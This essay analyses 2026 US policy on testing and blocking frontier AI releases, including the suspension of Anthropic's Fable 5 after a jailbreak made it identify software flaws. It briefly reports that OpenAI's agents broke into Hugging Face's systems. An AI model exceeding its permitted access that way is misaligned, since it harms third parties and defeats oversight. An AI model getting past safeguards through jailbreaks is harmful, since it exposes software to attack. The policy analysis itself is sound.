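The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial models for the Commerce Department. On May 5 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before release and study them afterwards. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

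Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none, so its testers can measure what a model is capable of, not just what a customer would see. Staff from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. Few private evaluators have access this good. But the agreements are meant to lead to "voluntary product improvements", and nothing in the announcement gives CAISI the power to delay a release, even if testing shows that the model is dangerous.

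The hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials, but the agreements also fulfilled a pledge the administration had made in July 2025, as Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) points out. The shift was therefore probably less sudden than it looked, although Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favored rapid innovation without guardrails.

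### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed a broader order on June 2. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary process for such models, with three parts:

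1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait considerably longer than a month. The order does not specify how long the partners would have the model to themselves.

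The section on reviews ends by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nevertheless called the order a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". The disclaimer covers only that section. A later clause preserves the powers departments already have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

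The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the key decision after consulting other officials. The wording seems to let the director decide both where the threshold lies and which models reach it, which invites the criticism that one agency sets and applies the standard. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has a professional interest in the skills it would be measuring. Developers see the assessments only "as appropriate", so a company that disagreed with a result might have little basis for challenging it. Fortune (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wanted a civilian-led system instead.

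The government has good reasons to classify the test itself, just as companies have good reasons to keep their own tests of dangerous skills private. Those reasons are weaker for the threshold, which officials could describe in general terms, as companies do in their safety frameworks. The test also measures only cyber skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon would not reach the threshold.

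### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. On June 12, it received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. The ban took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

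The letter did not explain the national security concern. Anthropic understood that it came from the Amazon researchers' report that a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, had led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic argued that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It said that if recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over such a finding became the general rule, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

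Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and the government did not give its evidence in the letter. But Anthropic named the weaker models that had reproduced the results, so other researchers could check this. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

The government had some reason to act quickly. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, it had the strongest hacking skills of any model Anthropic had released, and a jailbreak that unlocked all of those skills could have done a lot of damage. A narrow jailbreak is much less urgent. Anthropic controlled the weights and could have tightened its filter while the model stayed in use. It eventually trained a new classifier to block the technique.

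The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. It would score a jailbreak on four points: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first point. A scale like this would have given officials a better basis for a decision in June. However, the companies drafting it sell models, and they benefit if most jailbreaks are rated minor.

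Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not prevent the shutdown. Other developers could reasonably conclude that early cooperation would not protect them either.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

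The legal basis for the order was new and doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells a single company that it needs a license for an export. BIS, the department's bureau that restricts chip sales, administers these rules. In the letter, Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country. Commerce also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

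Under the export rules, a company that gives controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States may be treated as having sent it to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". It occurs only if the technology is "released", and the dispute is over whether answering a prompt counts as releasing it.

The essay is skeptical that using Fable 5 counts as a controlled release, because users never see its weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not alone count as a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which Anthropic itself has often complained about. But the rules also leave out compiled programs, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from them. If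 that possibility doesn't make a compiled program a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

Commerce had a better argument about Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because giving someone the weights is probably a release. That argument would have justified a much narrower order.

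Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. Commerce withdrew its controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether its reading of the rules is right. If it is, the government can shut down almost any closed American model with a confidential letter, since few companies can sort their users by nationality. This power would be harder to use on an open-weight model, because the rules exempt software that is already widely available.

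Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### How the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had more safeguards. That order makes sense if officials cared mainly about who was using the model.

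Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to a set of security commitments that Anthropic had made. Besides the new classifier, the company promised to:

- give the government earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them, with Anthropic staff on hand to help;
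- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and share its fixes for independent testing;
- provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research;
- work with officials and competitors on a shared but voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of these promises extended work Anthropic was already doing, and most would probably improve government testing. But the company made them while its best product was off the market, so they were only partly voluntary. Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Another developer could not tell from that word what it would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

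The government took a milder approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. This was only a request, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce act against a competitor. OpenAI said the government's reviews of its model were not sustainable.

### A rulebook that companies could not copy

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework on time, but would not say what it contained or who had seen it. The executive order had made the cyber test classified but not the framework, and an official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

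Officials showed the final text to selected companies the next day, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it that day, citing people briefed on the meetings. A covered model had to be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework did not clearly define the last two conditions. During the 30-day review, the rules would limit employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and require a log of everyone who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, which partly addresses the worry about the NSA judging models alone.

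Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage is more relevant to the product people will use, but it leaves developers little time to correct serious problems. A developer that learns about a dangerous skill in the last month before release can add a filter but can hardly repeat pretraining with different data.

The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend. Review before release matters more for these models, because nobody can recall them once their weights are public. The White House may have reasoned that the best open models were less capable, or that many came from China, where an American process has no authority. Neither reason would apply if an American company published the weights of a frontier model.

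A second report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of September 9, said that companies were working largely from memory because officials had not let anyone scan or photograph the White House framework for testing AI models. One source summarized the framework's definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The final text had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, although it was finished weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still unpublished.

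The secrecy drew criticism from people who usually disagree about regulation. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only tech companies know what is in it. Semafor reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes such rules, predicted a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Firms that had not attended the briefings had little reason to volunteer for a process they couldn't read about. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

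A company can't easily prepare for a standard it has seen only once, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply it evenly. The government could have published the definitions, deadlines and developers' rights while keeping the test questions secret. Nothing in the reported contents seems too sensitive for that.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and with Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. The companies agreed to four voluntary steps, including adopting "robust internal controls", having an independent outside auditor assess them, and forming a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of this or had promised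 to.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. He planned to appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people. Under the text, the steps may eventually be turned into law if that makes sense. On the same day, Trump promised never to stifle the technology's growth. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

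The accord became somewhat more definite in early December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The companies agreed to hire their outside auditors by December 31 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). This order is odd, because the companies have to choose their auditors before they have the standards the auditors will presumably use.

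A company can also choose an auditor who is unlikely to cause trouble. Avani Desai, the head of Schellman, a firm that sells such assessments, complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the auditors. Schellman would profit from accreditation rules, but the concern is fair because the accord does not penalize a company for hiring a weak auditor.

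Still, a public promise with a date gives journalists, investors and employees something to check. The promise could also gain some legal force, because California law would require a large developer to follow the accord's steps if it wrote them into its published safety framework. The accord doesn't ask companies to do this.

### Three bills in Congress

Several critics of the accord wanted binding rules. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told the Associated Press that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. By December 4, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government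 block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backers | Representative Lori Trahan, for the revised version | Senator Adam Schiff | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Approach to releases | The government can block a dangerous model | An advanced model needs approval before release | The government can block a dangerous model and has evaluators inside companies |
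| Other main feature | No binding federal safety standards | None as far-reaching as the approval rule | Liability for harm to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill. The July draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) names Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, as the member introducing it. Trahan's revised version requires the least of developers in advance. This would keep their costs low, but without binding standards a developer might comply fully with the law and still have its model blocked. The regulator could reduce that risk by announcing which test results would lead it to act.

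Under the MONITOR Act, the regulator would decide whether to approve a model before customers come to depend on it, which should prevent sudden recalls like the one in June. The regulator would also be responsible for every delay. OpenAI launched three GPT-6 models in September alone. If each needed approval, the regulator would have to hire many skilled testers or approve some models after a superficial look. The June executive order said it was not creating this kind of licensing.

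The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. Its liability rule covers a model's unintended actions against third parties, which seems to fit the attack on Hugging Face well. A developer that has to pay for such damage has a reason to prevent it, even without inspections. Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay for damage far greater than its assets.

The power to limit the growth of capabilities would be much harder to use. Officials would need a reliable measure of capability, which even developers have struggled to find. Most of the draft's measures would also not take effect for 18 months. If models kept improving ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, they would improve 27-fold in that time, and the tests Congress had in mind could be obsolete.

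All three bills would at least have a civilian department make the decision under a statute. That would address some objections to the events of June, although the letter also came from a civilian department, Commerce.

### Blocking releases or preparing for them

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on November 10, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) emphasize a different kind of protection, societal resilience, which they call the most neglected defense against AI risks. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, though they don't assume this leads to superintelligence. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organizations change than on what the models can do, so they urge governments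 to reform institutions.

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand or recover from an attack, whichever model the attacker used. Hospitals that repair their software quickly are safer from attacks that use Fable 5, a stolen model, or a Chinese open-weight model that no American regulator could have blocked. This is a strong argument for resilience when a ban would delay a capability by only a few months. The June order included some resilience measures, telling agencies to strengthen federal computer systems, set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools.

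However, slow organizational change is a problem for this strategy too. A small utility may take years to replace outdated equipment, while an attacker can start using a new model the day it is released. Some harms are also much harder to recover from than others. Engineers can repair a browser flaw within days, but nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. For such dangers, the power to stop a release is worth having, even if resilience would be the better investment in most other cases.

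The best argument for letting the government block model releases is that companies don't suffer all the harm their mistakes cause. OpenAI chose to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra when it had other new models to sell. A company with nothing else to sell might have released it. The government has already blocked two models under a law written for other purposes, so rejecting a new statute would not necessarily prevent blocking. A new statute could require officials to state their evidence, give the company a chance to reply and let a court review the decision.

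Blocking a model also does more good if someone uses the delay to prepare. Project Glasswing's partners had about two months to use Claude Mythos Preview to look for software flaws before Anthropic sold a model of the same class to the public. The June controls interfered with this kind of preparation for two weeks by taking Mythos 5 away from the organizations that were using it to defend critical software.
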